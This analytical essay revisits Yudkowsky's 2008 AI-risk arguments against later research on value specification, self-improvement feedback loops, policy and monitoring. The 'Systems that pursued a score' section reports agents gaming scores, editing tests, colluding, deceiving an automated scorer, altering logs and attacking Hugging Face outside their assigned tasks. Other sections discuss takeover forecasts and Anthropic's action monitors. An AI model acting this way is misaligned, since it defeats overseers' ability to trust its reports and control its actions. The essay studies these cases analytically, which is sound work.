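Most of the evidence in the 2008 AI chapter came from evolution, physics and imagined machines. Since then, companies have built systems that write, program and do part of their makers' research, so we can now compare some of Yudkowsky's claims with what happened.

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) trace the subject's history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They describe most work before 2000 as speculation. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to treat advanced AI as an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value. From 2012, better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, and the language models that followed proved surprisingly general.

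### How Bostrom and Yudkowsky restated the case

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom filled a gap in the AI chapter, which had said little about why an indifferent machine would interfere with people. He argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which he called the "orthogonality thesis". He also developed Omohundro's drives into "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and prevent interference. His best-known example is a machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory.

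Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's argument that even a machine with a modest goal might not finish its work and leave people alone. A machine that has to make a million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It can always raise its chance of success a little by counting again, so it might convert the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

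This answer assumes that the machine keeps maximising something, however small the gain. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most general intelligence known, don't obviously behave this way. They think it is unclear whether a general AI would.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made a bigger change in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what goals it ends up with. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, yet people now enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. In 2008 Yudkowsky had concentrated on builders who choose a bad goal or misunderstand their own code, but by 2025 his main worry was that current methods cannot reliably give a machine any goal.

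### What language models learned about human values

In the AI chapter's smiling-faces example, a machine learns the wrong category from pictures. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, seemed to understand what people wanted much better than that machine did. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) asks whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should therefore think the problem is easier than they once did.

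Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. Builders have specified them if they have a way to find out how good any outcome is, which they could in principle give to a powerful planner as its goal. An AI that merely understands human values might not provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett claims that MIRI expected specification to be hard because human values are complex, and that GPT-4 comes close to achieving it by judging outcomes openly and about as well as an ordinary person. He insists that he is not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand people.

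Yudkowsky argued against Hibbard that a few labelled pictures do not show which smiles the makers meant. Language models get much of this missing information from human writing. A model can generate an explanation that nobody wants a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, even if no one ever labelled a picture of such a galaxy.

Barnett's argument is about whether builders can write the goal down, and it leaves open whether a machine would adopt it. The usual reply, that a machine can know what people value without valuing it, is true but does not fully answer this argument.

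A better reply is that a specification can be good enough for ordinary use but fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one in every million outcomes is terrible but wrongly gets the top score from a model. A planner that evaluates ten outcomes has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding one of these, but a planner that evaluates ten million will find about ten and rank them above outcomes that are merely good.

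Barnett's argument therefore makes the smiling faces a poor example of what a machine is likely to misunderstand. The argument is much less reassuring about what a trained system will try to do, especially when the system can score highly without doing what its makers intended.

### Systems that pursued a score

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding high scores, and some systems have learned to raise their scores by cheating. In 2025, for example, evaluators asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. It found the answer the scoring software had already computed and returned that. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes the typical known case from early 2026 as a single AI agent (a program that carries out a long task largely by itself) editing a test so that it would pass, or opening an answer file it was not supposed to see.

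A far larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff, including Cotra, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

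Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks usually began the search for a way to cheat. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got the answers, so they worked together to deceive it and tried to alter the records of their actions. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

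This fits the AI chapter in two ways. The agents did harm as a step towards something else, without any sign that they hated anyone. Their written reasoning also shows that knowing something about what their makers wanted did not stop them, since agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident is much weaker evidence about what the agents ultimately wanted. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which they would have had little reason to do if each had cared only about its own score. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood, writes in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. According to a reader in a LessWrong discussion of the report, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A mixture of tendencies from training explains this behaviour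 better than a single fixed, shared goal.

It is also unclear which part of the training, if any, caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR thinks a full investigation should answer. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents to read much of them, though they describe the agents as often unreliable.

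In her essay, Cotra, speaking only for herself, says the incident feels to her like more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, one that more capable models could later expand. A commenter on the essay suggests, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped.

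The commenter's explanation is not very reassuring, since Yudkowsky warned about machines that pursue a badly chosen target too hard. But Cotra's forecast requires agents whose aims last beyond the test they are taking. The agents that cheated were willing to make sacrifices for one another, which is some evidence of wider aims, but a week of cheating on a test is far from enough to establish that they would plan for years.

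### Barnett's case for trade instead of takeover

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett rejects an assumption behind most of this debate, that powerful AIs with the wrong goals would try to seize control. He expects them to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He doesn't deny that they may become more intelligent than people, but he thinks AIs whose goals differ from ours may well make people better off, because trade can benefit both sides.

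The main question is whether trade would remain more attractive than force for an AI. A person who breaks the law usually faces a much stronger society, but the first superintelligence in the AI chapter would not, because it could disable its rivals within days. If there were many AIs of similar strength, they would need contracts and courts to deal with one another, and those institutions might also protect people's property. That protection could still fail if the AIs excluded people from it.

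Barnett's forecast therefore fits best with Hanson's view that gains in AI would spread among many owners. The Hugging Face incident is a poor test of the forecast because the agents that took information without permission had no money or legal standing to buy it.

### Estimates of the feedback loop

Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor, in which the reaction sustained itself once k passed 1, but he had no way to estimate k for AI. Several researchers have since tried to measure something similar. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". They study the efficiency of AI training, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. If a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further gains by more than 1%, progress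 accelerates even without additional researchers or chips.

The threshold in the economists' model is 1, as in the reactor. With k below 1, the improvements stop after a limited total, whereas progress below the economists' threshold continues at a falling percentage rate. For example, a level that grows at a rate equal to its square root has a strength of 0.5 on their measure and never stops growing.

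They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- The first is how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster. They set it at 1, because both have been roughly tripling every year.
- The second is how much research effort increases with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI.
- The third is how many points AI gains from better efficiency. They put it at 6.5 points each time efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7.

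The product is above 1 only if the second number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point would therefore have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Recent productivity gains per point seem to have been smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

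Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even the top of that range, spread over 16 points, would be only about 4% a point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise warns that accurate answers to such surveys are difficult to get. The two warnings are not independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

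The average may also hide a recent rise, since newer models help with research much more than older ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This evidence suggests that the loop was probably below the threshold in the period studied and has been getting stronger. It doesn't establish whether or when AI will cross the threshold.

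### What could keep k above 1

The reactor analogy left out what determines k. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes an answer, which he calls a "reproduction number". He takes the increase in research productivity from a small improvement in AI, keeps only the part that survives testing and reaches the next system, and divides it by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next.

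In his basic model, more money and computing power speed up progress without changing this number, because they also use up the easy improvements faster. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI has passed the threshold. An AI just above the threshold might also look much like one just below it for some time. As progress gets harder, the number can fall below 1 again and end the acceleration.

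The time between generations also limits how fast AI can improve. Suppose each generation takes six months and multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.5. Hiring more researchers can't make the effect grow faster than that unless they also shorten the six months. This delay slows growth, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI could approach infinite ability in a finite time only if the delay quickly shrank towards zero. Yudkowsky assumed such a shrinking delay in his 1996 essay, where each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before.

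Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. If two equal laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and pass on gains to the other with a strength of 0.4, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Hanson had argued that leaks of knowledge would stop one AI from getting far ahead. In this example, the leaks also make the acceleration possible. Yudkowsky could turn out to be right about speed, and Hanson about the lack of a single winner.

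A slow step elsewhere could stop the process. If two parts of training each use half the computing power, an AI that eliminates the computing needed for one part can only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Models often beat people who have eight to 40 hours to optimise a program, but solve few complex debugging problems. Such uneven results are hard to place on the AI chapter's single line from the village idiot to Einstein.

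His claim that sharp jumps were the most likely course also looks too confident beside later forecasts. In a 2025 study that the economists cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. These are opinions about a limited period, so they do not rule out a later jump.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

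Anthropic published figures in September 2026 that seem to describe the loop directly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it does not yet work without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured.

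According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. An outside group might rate the same work differently, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

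The 26% share is also not an estimate of k. If it measured working time, and Claude did that work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining tasks could raise this figure, while delays elsewhere could lower it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But people's ability to review code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

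Two papers from October 2026 describe what would be stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a gain as positive if the successor that an AI helps to build can make another improvement of similar size with less effort, or a bigger one with the same resources. To count as recursive self-improvement, the gains must continue through a series of successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes help with research from a reliable process that sustains itself. This process can involve many agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres, which is much closer to how Anthropic works than the single AI rewriting its own code that Yudkowsky often imagined.

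### From one careful group to an international ban

In 2008, Yudkowsky preferred a strategy in which a small group would build a friendly AI before anyone less careful built a dangerous one. The Singularity Institute had set out to build such an AI itself. Burden and colleagues report that it later turned from creating advanced AI to studying its dangers, though they could not establish exactly when.

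In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected safety research to succeed in time, so its priority was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares call for the same halt in their 2025 book. They have replaced a strategy that needed one capable group with one that needs nearly every powerful state to cooperate. Yudkowsky had previously considered strategies of that kind slow or unworkable.

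Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about controlling computers. In the AI chapter he saw little hope for limits on supercomputers, because ordinary machines would soon catch up with them. In 2025 he and Soares suggested that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Such limits look more practical now that leading AI systems need huge data centres, which inspectors can find.

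The old objection still has some force. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in ten years a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about two. A limit on chips alone would therefore stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop research into more efficient methods.

The need for data centres has made the original plan harder. Yudkowsky thought a small group might succeed with $100 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that American data-centre projects worth $85 billion, or 850 times as much, were cancelled over three years. A small charity could hardly have competed at that scale, even if it had known how to make an AI friendly.

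Former OpenAI employees who wanted to take more care founded Anthropic in 2021, but it became one of several companies racing to build more capable systems. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules and called the fears "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves. Yudkowsky had good reason to doubt that political agreement would come quickly, but his alternative also failed to prevent a race.

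Yudkowsky's warning about methods that engineers don't understand has held up better. The leading systems are now neural networks, and their builders still can't tell what a system's goals are from its design. Anthropic therefore relies partly on watching what its systems do. According to Mint, it had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those went to a person.

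In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. According to IT之家, the company explained that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the percentage understates the effort. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted safety work to come first, so that builders would know what an AI was aiming at before they made it powerful.
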